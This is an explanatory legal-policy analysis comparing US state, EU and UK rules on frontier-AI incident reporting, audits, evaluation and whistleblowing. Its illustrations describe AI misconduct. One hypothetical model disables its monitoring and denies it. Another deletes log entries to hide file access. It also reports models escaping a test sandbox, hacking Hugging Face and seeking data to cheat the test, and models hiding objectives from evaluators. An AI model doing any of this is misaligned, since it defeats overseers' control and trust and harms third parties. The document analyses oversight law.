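A California Legislature analysis describes SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency" to make developers safe and accountable. According to the law's findings, public trust would benefit from more information about what frontier models can do. Publication also lets people outside government check developers' work and learn from it without waiting for an agency to hire experts or decide to act. For example, an academic might notice that a test was too easy, or a rival company might copy a good safeguard.

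The case for confidential reporting is that the most useful evidence is often unsafe to publish. To judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, an expert may need to know which questions it answered correctly and how testers got past its safeguards, which a criminal would also want to know. Companies may also be more willing to describe a near miss if competitors and journalists can't read about it.

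But a confidential report is useful only if somebody competent reads and acts on it. If the AI Office accepted a weak Model Report, the public might never find out. New York has planned some expert help for its regulator, DIGIT. A new research centre at Binghamton University will work with DIGIT to review companies' frameworks, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). But under the current rules, DIGIT has no automatic access to the full test results behind a release.

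It would be better to publish the conclusions and give the regulator the evidence behind them. The Code requires developers to give the regulator the evidence but requires a public summary only in some cases, while California and New York always require the summary but don't collect the evidence. DIGIT might be able to require the evidence by regulation, but California would probably need to amend its statute. Until then, a Cal OES official who doubts Cedar's public summary has no right under SB 53 to see the Model Report that Cedar sent to Brussels.

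## Must the same incident be reported everywhere, and how fast?

Developers must report some incidents only in the EU and others only in California and New York. The two states define a reportable incident in the same words but set different deadlines, while the EU has its own list of harms, with four deadlines. A developer that always meets the shortest deadline should never be late, but it still has to decide separately which authorities to tell.

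### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) list the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
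- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The wording is identical except for the numbering and an "or" that New York added before the last item. Gluck's chart adds "loss of property" to the item on loss of control, which would make many more incidents qualify, but neither enacted text contains those words.

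The first three items require actual harm. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators narrowed some categories this way when they amended the bill. One injured person is enough for the items on weights and loss of control. The item on catastrophic risk presumably requires harm above the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. If a model helped plan a gas attack that killed 12 people, a regulator could argue that the risk of a much larger death toll had materialised, but that is not a natural reading of the text.

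The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in draft guidance, European Commission, 2025). Commitment 9 of the Code uses the same harms and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights (*Code of Practice for GPAI*, 2025).

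The Act's definition prevails if it conflicts with the Code, so a company might dispute this addition by arguing that a breach which led to none of the Act's harms was not a serious incident. That argument would be weak from a signatory, since the Code expressly names such breaches, but stronger from a company like Meta, which never agreed to the Code.

The EU sets no minimum number of victims. Suppose a nurse relies on a wrong drug dose from Cedar's model and a patient dies. Cedar must report the death to the AI Office, but not to California or New York, because nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold. Cedar must also report only to the AI Office if the model permanently disables a city's water supply, causing $200 million in damage but no injuries.

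Cedar may have another reporting duty in the EU if it also sells a high-risk AI system, such as a tool for screening job applicants. Article 73 of the Act will require providers of those systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025). The rest of this comparison covers the duty for general-purpose models.

### When each clock starts

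| Rules | Type of incident | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Any critical safety incident | Discovering the incident | 15 days | Cal OES |
| California | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Discovering that risk | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| New York | Any critical safety incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours | DIGIT |
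| New York | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Discovering that risk | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| The Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| The Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | As above | 5 days | As above |
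| The Code | Death of a person | As above | 10 days | As above |
| The Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | As above | 15 days | As above |
| The Code | Follow-up on an unresolved incident | Filing the initial report | At least every 4 weeks | As above |
| The Code | Final report | Resolving the incident | 60 days | As above |
| AI Act, for companies that have not signed | Any serious incident | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | As above |

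Under California's enacted law, the 15-day reporting period starts at discovery of the incident, which could come months after the incident if a thief hides the theft well. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee instead counts the 15 days from the incident.

New York's reporting period can start before a developer has concluded that an incident occurred. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), it starts when the developer either determines that an incident occurred or learns facts that would justify a reasonable belief that one did. A company might claim that the "or" lets it wait for its own formal determination, but that reading would make the reasonable-belief provision redundant, since the company could postpone its deadline by delaying the determination.

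Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. Cedar could read about a power cut for a week without having to report it, but would have two days to report once it learned that its model had helped cause the damage. The duty also applies without proof if a company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm. The Code allows later reporting only "in exceptional circumstances".

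The states' 24-hour rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident, and three of the four kinds require that harm has already happened. If thieves stole Cedar's weights and credibly threatened to kill someone with them tomorrow, the rule would not clearly apply, although any sensible company would call the police. A 24-hour report goes to whichever authority suits the emergency. Telling the police does not clearly discharge the duty to report to Cal OES or DIGIT, so Cedar should report to those offices as well.

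CSIS reported that Illinois has a 15-day deadline, as California does, but METR gives 72 hours and cites section 15(c) of the Illinois law. METR updated its comparison after Governor Pritzker signed that law, so its figure is more likely to be right. If so, Illinois took this deadline from New York, which weakens the argument that its drafters worked from California's text.

The EU also expects much more information than the states do. A signatory's initial report must cover the following, as far as the company knows:

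- when the incident started and ended;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- the model and the evidence of its involvement;
- the company's response;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident, and any pattern of near misses. In California and New York, a developer that learns more after its first report may amend it but doesn't have to.

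The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025 that follows Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Meta could use the template without accepting the rest of the Code. The law firm act legal writes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but that it "remains to be seen" whether this will hold in practice.

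### Stolen weights and no injuries

Suppose Cedar has signed the Safety and Security chapter, and someone steals the weights of a model it has released. Nobody is hurt at first.

| Time in 2027 | What Cedar learns | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 5 April, 09:00 | A server that holds weights has sent a large file to an unknown address | Investigate |
| Monday 5 April, 15:00 | The file contained a full copy of the weights | Report to the AI Office within five days |
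| Monday 5 April, 18:00 | Nobody has been hurt | Nothing in California or New York |
| Thursday 8 April, 15:00 | Nothing new after 72 hours | Still nothing in New York |
| Saturday 10 April, 15:00 | Nothing new | Have the initial report with the AI Office by now |
| Tuesday 20 April, 10:00 | Criminals used the stolen model to attack a hospital, and a patient was injured | Start the clocks in both states, and a new five-day clock under the Code |
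| Wednesday 21 April, 10:00 | The attack still endangers other patients | Have told a suitable authority by now |
| Friday 23 April, 10:00 | | Have reported to DIGIT by now |
| Sunday 25 April, 10:00 | | Have reported the hospital attack to the AI Office by now |
| Wednesday 5 May, 10:00 | | Have reported to Cal OES by now |

To be cautious, Cedar could count the Code's first five days from 09:00 on 5 April, when it already had some reason to suspect a theft. If the attack permanently disrupted the hospital's operations, the Code's two-day deadline would apply instead, and Cedar would have to report by 22 April.

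For fifteen days, the AI Office is the only one of these authorities that Cedar has to tell about the theft. This is odd in California, where Cedar's framework must explain how it secures its unreleased weights. Those weights are its most valuable and dangerous asset, yet Cedar could lose them without having to tell Cal OES.

Cedar's lawyers might also dispute that the theft "results in" the patient's injury, because the criminals' decision to attack came in between. That argument should fail because stealing a file almost never injures anyone directly. The category would be nearly empty if it excluded injuries caused by what thieves do with the weights.

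### A model that deceives its testers

Suppose Cedar tells an unreleased model that nobody is watching and gives it a chance to switch off its own monitoring. The model switches it off and then denies doing so. Cedar does not have to report this in California or New York, because it designed the test to provoke this behaviour.

That exception makes sense because, without it, the companies that look hardest for deception would file the most reports, and some might look less hard.

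The answer changes if the model does the same thing in a test with a different purpose. At 10:00 on Wednesday 5 May, an engineer notices a gap in the log of a routine coding test. By 11:00 on Thursday, her team has established that the model deleted the entries to hide that it had opened files outside the test. At 15:00 on Friday, Cedar's risk committee determines that this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, because the same deception would have worked against the monitoring on Cedar's most sensitive systems.

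If New York's 72 hours run from the committee's determination, Cedar's report is due by 15:00 on Monday 10 May. But DIGIT could argue that the facts known on Thursday already supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, which would make the report due by 11:00 on Sunday 9 May. Cedar should file by then. If it discovered the incident on Thursday, its report to Cal OES is due by Friday 21 May.

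Cedar probably does not have to report anything to the AI Office at this stage. A model that undermines oversight during a test fits the definition of deception in the Code's glossary, but deception alone is not on the list of reportable harms. The event looks more like a "near miss", the Code's term for a situation that could have become a serious incident. Cedar would have to mention it only in a report on a later serious incident that seemed connected.

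If one of the files the model opened contained its own weights, Cedar might have a serious cybersecurity breach to report by Tuesday 11 May, because the Code's definition of exfiltration includes unauthorised access as well as copying.

The state rule is weak because the company decides whether its model has demonstrated materially increased risk. If Cedar's committee had called the deleted entries a harmless quirk, Cedar would have filed nothing, and neither office would have known there was anything to question. A developer might also describe nearly every test as partly designed to detect deception. Its written test plans would be the best evidence against that claim, but neither state requires developers to file them.

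### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw that let them out, then used further flaws and credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They obtained information there that would help them cheat on the test.

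Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, according to Diario TI's news report *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) explains that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test because the models were supposed to stay inside the sandbox.

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener blamed the law's narrowness and said Newsom had made a mistake by vetoing SB 1047 and signing a weaker law. The reporting question is separate from California's lawsuit over the incident.

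The state's position on the three categories that require harm was well founded. A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage fits none of them, even if the developer has clearly lost control of its models.

The category for deceptive models is harder to rule out. OpenAI intended to measure hacking skill, not to find out whether its models would leave the sandbox and attack a real company. Cheating on a test is deceptive in the ordinary sense. Models that can break into another company without human direction also seem to show an increased risk of autonomous cyberattacks, which are on the states' list of catastrophic risks.

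But the model must deceive the developer, and do so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A model that escapes through a software flaw defeats a control without necessarily deceiving anyone, and one that uses someone else's credentials deceives Hugging Face, not OpenAI. OpenAI could also argue that the test was designed to elicit hacking. California's answer seems the more natural reading, unless the models also hid their activity from OpenAI's monitoring.

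If that reading is right, the law may require a developer to report a model that deletes a few log entries and harms nobody, but not one that attacks another company.

If the same thing happened after the RAISE Act takes effect, OpenAI would face the same uncertainty in New York and have only 72 hours to resolve it, unless DIGIT had already settled the question by regulation.

The incident fits the Code's wording much better. OpenAI has signed the Code, and its models carried out a cyberattack, which the Code gives as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. Since OpenAI knew of its models' involvement by 21 July, its initial report to the AI Office would have been due no later than 26 July. This is a reading of the text, not an official finding.

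Commitment 9 covers a model's entire life, so the attack is not exempt just because it happened during a test. OpenAI might object that one of the models was an internal prototype it never meant to release, and that the AI Act excludes models used only for research before they reach the market. That objection would not apply to any model OpenAI had already released in the EU.

### OpenAI's request to California

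On 22 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes the company as wanting the law to "be amended to expand safeguards". According to Diario TI, OpenAI made two proposals:

- developers should have to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past other companies' security and expose confidential information;
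- cybersecurity duties should cover the whole of development, including a model's attempts to get around its developer's internal controls.

Both proposals follow closely from what went wrong in July. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) also makes this connection in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

Journalists presented the request as a reversal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes SB 53 as a law that OpenAI had opposed. Diario TI instead calls the request a change of emphasis, because OpenAI's letter to Newsom in August 2025 asked for harmonised rules and warned about the cost of a patchwork, but did not mention SB 53 by name. That description is safer if the letter is the main evidence.

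As Diario TI describes them, neither proposal would change the definition of a critical safety incident, so California could adopt both and still not require a company to report the next break-in of this kind. Better monitoring would help the developer notice a break-in sooner, but the state might again learn about it from the news.

Newsom's September order asked for a broader list of reportable incidents, and Ziosi and her co-authors wrote in November that California must ensure that the government receives sufficient information on serious incidents. A simple amendment would cover any case in which a frontier model gains unauthorised access to a computer system outside its developer's control, even if nobody is hurt. The main drawback would be extra reports about trivial intrusions, which could be limited by requiring incidents to be serious, as the Code does.

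The main sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws did not want to rely on legislation alone, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. In a joint statement on 4 September, Wiener, Bores and Illinois Representative Daniel Didech called the incident "a warning shot" and urged the leading companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with outside verification.

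### Does the shortest deadline satisfy everyone?

Cedar could meet every deadline for a first report by reporting each incident within 24 hours of first suspecting it. A 72-hour rule based on New York's law would be enough for ordinary reports in both states, but too slow for damage to critical infrastructure under the Code or for an imminent danger to life.

Reporting faster doesn't resolve the differences in definitions. If Cedar reported only what the states define as critical safety incidents, it would not tell the AI Office about the harmless theft or the patient who received the wrong dose. If it reported only the incidents on the Code's list, it would leave out the deleted log entries.

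Cedar might therefore send every report to all three offices, but this could backfire because the states' public-records exemptions cover reports of a "critical safety incident". If Cedar told Cal OES about a theft that had injured nobody, which it has no duty to report, a journalist could request the report and argue that the exemption doesn't apply. Other exemptions might protect the report, but Cedar couldn't be certain of that.

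Cedar would do better to write one factual account of each incident and start counting time from the first suspicion. Staff would then check the event separately against the states' four categories and the Code's list. The Code's initial report contains most of what the states ask for, so Cedar would only need to add why the event qualifies under state law and whether it involved internal use.

A report written within a day or two will have gaps, but the Code lets a signatory record what it doesn't yet know, and Cedar can amend its state reports later. California's fifteen-day deadline should produce better first reports, but the state's legislature stressed in its findings the need to inform public authorities "promptly" of "ongoing and emerging risks". New York's approach of a quick report followed by corrections meets that need better, because fifteen days is a long time to wait for news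 that a model has learned to hide what it does.

### Who can see the reports?

Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests but allow officials to share them. In California, Cal OES or the Attorney General may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Before sending it, the office must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The clause does not mention other states or foreign governments, so it gives Cal OES no clear authority to send a report to DIGIT or the AI Office.

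New York's office has more freedom. Its power to share summaries of internal-use risk with other government entities also covers incident reports, so DIGIT could send them to Cal OES and perhaps the AI Office. DIGIT "may consider" the same risks to companies but doesn't have to. A report stays exempt from disclosure after DIGIT shares it, but only under New York's own records law. If DIGIT sent Cedar's report to an agency in another state, that state's law would probably determine whether the public could read it.

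In the EU, a signatory reports to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. It may redact information that other EU law requires it to withhold. The AI Act's confidentiality rules also cover the information that providers submit under Article 55.

None of this guarantees that one regulator will tell another about an incident. The AI Office could have a full account of a stolen model while Cal OES and DIGIT knew nothing about it.

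Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to both state offices. A company in Hugging Face's position could therefore file its own report, although the offices are only required to review reports from developers. Under the Code, signatories must make it easier for users and other companies to report serious incidents to the signatory or to the authorities.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences these reports will have, and that the public may not be able to see them. Annual summaries may be the main public evidence. Cal OES must send an anonymised summary to the legislature and the governor, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. DIGIT's first summary is due a year later and must also include any changes to the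 Act that DIGIT recommends. Under California's reading of SB 53, the first Cal OES summary need not mention the Hugging Face break-in.

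## Who checks a developer's claims?

In the earlier example, Cedar's new model solved 36 of 100 hacking tasks, and Cedar reported that this was below its framework's threshold of 40. That report could be misleading if Cedar's testers missed something the model can do, if Cedar skipped a step it had promised in its framework, or if it left out a warning from its own staff.

Each of these failures needs a different check. An external evaluator tests the model, an auditor compares the company's conduct with its obligations, and an employee with legal protection can report what managers want to keep quiet. The Code relies mainly on evaluators. California protects employees, and Illinois will protect them from January 2027 and require audits a year later. New York's RAISE Act requires none of these checks.

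| Check | The Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation of the model | Required, with two exceptions | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far it used any | Same as California | Same as California |
| External audit of compliance | "As appropriate" | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Protection for employees who report risks | EU whistleblower law, plus examples of good practice in the Code | Special rules in SB 53 | No special rules | Special rules, plus an addition to the general whistleblower law |

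### External evaluation under the Code

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models, but CSIS notes that they may do this themselves. The Code requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test a model in addition to their own staff, according to the passage quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. METR explains that signatories must do this for each new frontier model, and then at least every six months for their most capable models.

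A signatory doesn't need an external evaluator for a "similarly safe or safer model". Suppose Cedar releases a smaller version of a model it has already assessed. If the new version scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks, and Cedar has no other reason to think it more dangerous, Cedar may rely on the earlier assessment. It must make this comparison separately for each risk. If the new version were better at programming but no better at biology, Cedar would still need external testing for cyberattack risk. Benchmarks show changes in ability well, but they could easily miss a change in behaviour, such as a new tendency to deceive.

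The other exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the developer must first make reasonable efforts to find one, and evaluators must have relevant technical expertise and follow strict security and confidentiality rules. Few organisations meet those conditions, so a developer that starts looking two weeks before launch may well find nobody free, and such a late search shouldn't count as a reasonable effort.

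Whichever exception Cedar uses, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires it to justify that choice to the AI Office in the Model Report. Cedar should also be more cautious about releasing the model without an outside test, because the Code's safety margin has to allow for weaknesses in the assessment.

Evaluators should get much more access than an ordinary customer. The Future of Life Institute lists the model's chains of thought (its written reasoning), its activations (the numbers it computes internally) and the version with the fewest safeguards. Testing that version shows what Cedar's model could do for a hacker who had removed its refusals. METR adds that this deeper access depends on whether it is compatible with the model's security, which gives a cautious or uncooperative developer some room to refuse.

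The recommended minimum of 20 business days also affects the launch schedule. For a release on Tuesday 1 June 2027, evaluators would have to start by 4 May, or earlier to allow for public holidays and time to fix any problems they find.

Testing continues after release. The European Commission's text requires signatories to give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. Signatories may not train models on the evaluators' work without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. They can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days. If an evaluator told Cedar about a serious flaw on Monday 5 July 2027, Cedar could usually delay publication only until 16 August.

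The Code's rules on external testing were controversial from the start. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported that the first draft already called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". CSIS writes that companies objected that the requirement went beyond the AI Act, while Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The companies had a fair legal point, since Article 55 of the Act doesn't mention external evaluators. But signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta did not sign, so it can rely on its own testers if it persuades the AI Office that their work is good enough.

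### What California and New York left optional

In both states, Cedar could say in its transparency report that it used no outside evaluators, unless it had committed to using them in its framework. If UK AISI had tested the model by agreement, Cedar could mention that in the report.

Earlier bills in California and New York included stronger outside checks. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required annual audits by independent assessors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Legislators added an evaluator requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, but it wasn't in the final text. Bores's original RAISE bill in New York included third-party review, which was removed after what CSIS calls "fierce opposition".

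CSIS discusses all these provisions as "third-party evaluations", which obscures an important difference between auditing a company and having outside experts test what its model can do. SB 1047's annual audits were checks on the company, as Illinois's are.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that SB 53 kept SB 1047's claims about catastrophic risk but lost the means of verifying them. That is fair about outside checks, but they overstate the losses by including civil penalties, which SB 53 sets at up to $1 million per violation.

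### The Illinois audit

Illinois adopted an audit requirement after the other two states had given up on one. Its House of Representatives passed SB 315 unanimously on 27 May 2026, as Varona (2026) reported in *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*, and Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until 2029.

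The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires developers to publish and follow a framework, issue transparency reports and send summaries of risks from internal use. Section 10 also bans misleading statements. The audit doesn't directly cover incident-reporting deadlines or whistleblower rules because they are in other sections.

METR calls this a procedural audit because the Act does not require the auditor to assess whether a model is safe. Suppose Cedar's framework promises 20 working days of outside testing before each release, and Cedar stops after 15. The auditor should report the deviation, Cedar's explanation and any recommendations. But if Cedar's testers followed every step and still missed an effective hacking technique, the auditor might have no deviation to report. The same could be true if Cedar had set its threshold at 90 tasks instead of 40.

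The ban on misleading statements gives a diligent auditor some reason to look further. The auditor would have to read the underlying evidence to decide whether Cedar could reasonably claim that its model posed little risk of cyberattacks. The auditor would still not be running new tests.

Cedar chooses and pays its own auditor. The Act bars each company from having a financial interest in the other, and bars Cedar from making payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. But no official has to approve the auditor, and an auditor that hopes to be rehired the next year has a reason to be lenient. Under the draft Great American AI Act, a federal body would license the organisations that audit developers, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center.

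The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted copies of everything Cedar has published under the Act. Cedar may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Cedar must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. If those offices ask for more, Cedar may still make the redactions the Act permits, so the auditor may know considerably more than the state.

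### Protected reports by employees

An employee may know about a problem months before an evaluator or auditor gets involved. Suppose Priya works on Cedar's safety team and believes the model could solve far more than 36 hacking tasks with better tools, but her managers have told her to leave this out of the report. Her legal position depends partly on where she works.

In California, SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing risk. METR explains that these employees can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with authority over risk. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The developer must also tell them their rights and give them a way to report anonymously within the company.

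Priya's colleague in sales has narrower protection. California's general labour law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of SB 53 to the government or to a suitable person inside the company. But it protects reports of a danger that breaks no law only if the employee works on risk. The Future of Privacy Forum writes that SB 53 also protects contractors, whereas METR, which cites the Labor Code, describes protection only for employees. A contractor would be wise to get legal advice before relying on the wider reading.

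New York's RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers, because legislators removed its employee protections before passing it. They would have to rely on the state's general labour law. CSIS calls the removal a missed opportunity. METR's summary table lists the same obligations for New York as for California, including whistleblower protections, but the amended Act contains no such protections.

Illinois copied most of California's rules and added to them. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a large developer must send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses its anonymous channel. Every quarter, it must also share the reports with its officers and directors, except those accused in them. The Act also amends the state's Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who discloses a violation in good faith. That amendment doesn't limit who may receive the disclosure, so METR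 suggests it may protect an employee who goes to the press.

The Illinois drafters made one mistake that could affect Priya. They exempted employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public-records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 doesn't provide for any reports. A court would probably correct the number, but until one does, someone could argue that her report to the state is open to the public.

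In the EU, whistleblowers get enforceable protection from the Whistleblowing Directive, not from the Code. METR writes that the directive protects employees whose contracts fall under EU law. The Code lists annual reminders of the company's whistleblower policy and a ban on retaliation only as examples of a "healthy risk culture". METR treats the annual reminder as a firm commitment, which is stronger than the European Commission's text. The example on retaliation is still broad, covering people who publish information about systemic risks as well as those who take it to the authorities.

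CSIS considers the EU's existing whistleblower protections quite strict. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter were less satisfied and recommended a dedicated channel at the AI Office that would accept anonymous reports and give whistleblowers the same rights as national channels do. The AI Office now has an online whistleblower tool, which meets at least part of that recommendation.

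### Do the three state laws form one layered system?

The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that three state laws together create "a coherent compliance regime", in which California supplies transparency, New York adds incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois adds audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) instead describes "an emerging patchwork".

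The texts partly support both descriptions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the same core template in all three laws, and DLA Piper (2026) finds them very similar apart from the audit. But Illinois enacted a complete law rather than only adding an audit to duties that developers already had elsewhere. The law uses California's wording for the framework ("approaches", not "handles") and New York's disclosure statement. The Act's text also includes New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

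A developer therefore has to file almost everything again. From January 2027, Cedar must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, DIGIT and two offices in Illinois. It must renew its disclosure statement every year in Illinois and every two years in New York. Illinois accepts compliance with a designated federal law as a substitute for its own, but only if that law requires independent audits. It doesn't accept compliance with another state's law.

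The audit in SB 315 may also have local origins. An earlier Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, would have required a yearly audit of whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol, but it did not become law. Legislators who already had that idea did not need a joint plan with California and New York to write SB 315.

Still, the laws could work as layers for a company that publishes one framework for all three states, though legally they remain separate sets of duties. New York would require Cedar to make detailed promises, and the Illinois auditor would check whether Cedar kept them. Since Cedar must publish the auditor's report, the Attorneys General of California and New York could use it to look for breaches of their own laws. If Cedar wrote a separate, vaguer framework for Illinois, the auditor would have much less to check.

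### Should audits be mandatory?

The main argument for audits is that a state can't enforce a framework if it never learns a company broke it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. If Cedar cut its outside testing from 20 days to 15, California officials would probably find out only through an employee or a leak, while Illinois officials should be able to read about it in the audit report. Managers who know an auditor will examine the test records also have a stronger reason not to cut the test short.

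One practical objection is that few firms understand frontier models well enough to audit their developers, and many of those firms already do paid work for the developers. The Act doesn't define a "financial interest". If a testing firm earned half its income from Cedar, it would be hard to call the firm independent. But a rule that excluded every such firm might leave only general auditors who know little about AI.

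Audits can also make vague promises look good. Cedar's rival never committed to outside testing, so it could skip the testing and still pass its audit. Customers who compared the two audit reports might wrongly conclude that the rival was safer.

Seth and Sankarapu raise a more basic problem for both evaluators and auditors. A test can show that a model has an ability, but not that it has no hidden objective, because a model that hides its objective during the test produces the same results as a model without one. Even for abilities, Cedar's score shows only that its model can solve at least 36 tasks, and the model may be able to solve more.

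Examining a model's internal activity may help. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which simple detectors trained on this activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Outside verifiers seldom have the access this requires, though the Code's list includes activations. Seth and Sankarapu concede that these methods are not yet mature enough to settle the question by themselves.

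This is only a weak argument against having an audit, though it is a good reason not to present one as proof of safety. The Illinois auditor has the narrower task of determining whether the company did what the law and its own framework required, and can usually do so from company records. Illinois is more open to criticism for requiring an outsider to check the records but not the model. California may start with the model instead, since Newsom asked for recommendations on mandatory external evaluators in his September order.

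## What does the UK expect without a statute?

The UK expects frontier developers to publish a safety framework, hold back models whose risks they can't control, and let government scientists test new models before release. None of this is a legal duty. Companies promised the first two at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and testing depends on voluntary agreements with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). By early December 2026, ministers were taking a cyber security bill through Parliament but had announced no bill on frontier AI.

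### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists sixteen original signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

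Only eight of these sixteen companies were on the Commission's list of full signatories to the EU Code in September 2026, and xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign the Code a year after signing in Seoul.

According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a severe risk would become "intolerable" unless the company reduced it. The framework also had to set out how the company would keep risks below those thresholds. If it couldn't, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The companies also promised to assign responsibility and resources for this work and to be open about how they carried it out.

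Suppose Cedar had signed, and its framework said that no model should enable an amateur to shut down a power grid. If a partly trained model could already do this and Cedar's safeguards kept failing, Cedar would have to stop training the model as well as cancel its release. However, Cedar would choose the threshold itself. Signatories agreed to work with governments and others on defining thresholds, but they don't need a government's approval.

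*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the text, which describes these promises as "voluntary commitments". No British statute makes them legally binding, so no regulator can fine a company for breaking one. Ministers can only complain or ask the company to explain itself.

Breaking a voluntary commitment could still lead to legal trouble in the United States. If Cedar released a model above its own threshold and then assured the public that it was honouring its Seoul commitments, California could penalise the false assurance, though not the release, as a misleading statement about how Cedar manages catastrophic risk. New York could do the same from January.

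### Have the companies kept their promises?

The promise to publish is the easiest to check. Frameworks were due by the AI summit in France in early 2025, and enough companies have published them that the Oxford researchers cited by CSIS could compare them with the Code. But a company can publish on time and still set its thresholds so high that they never affect a decision.

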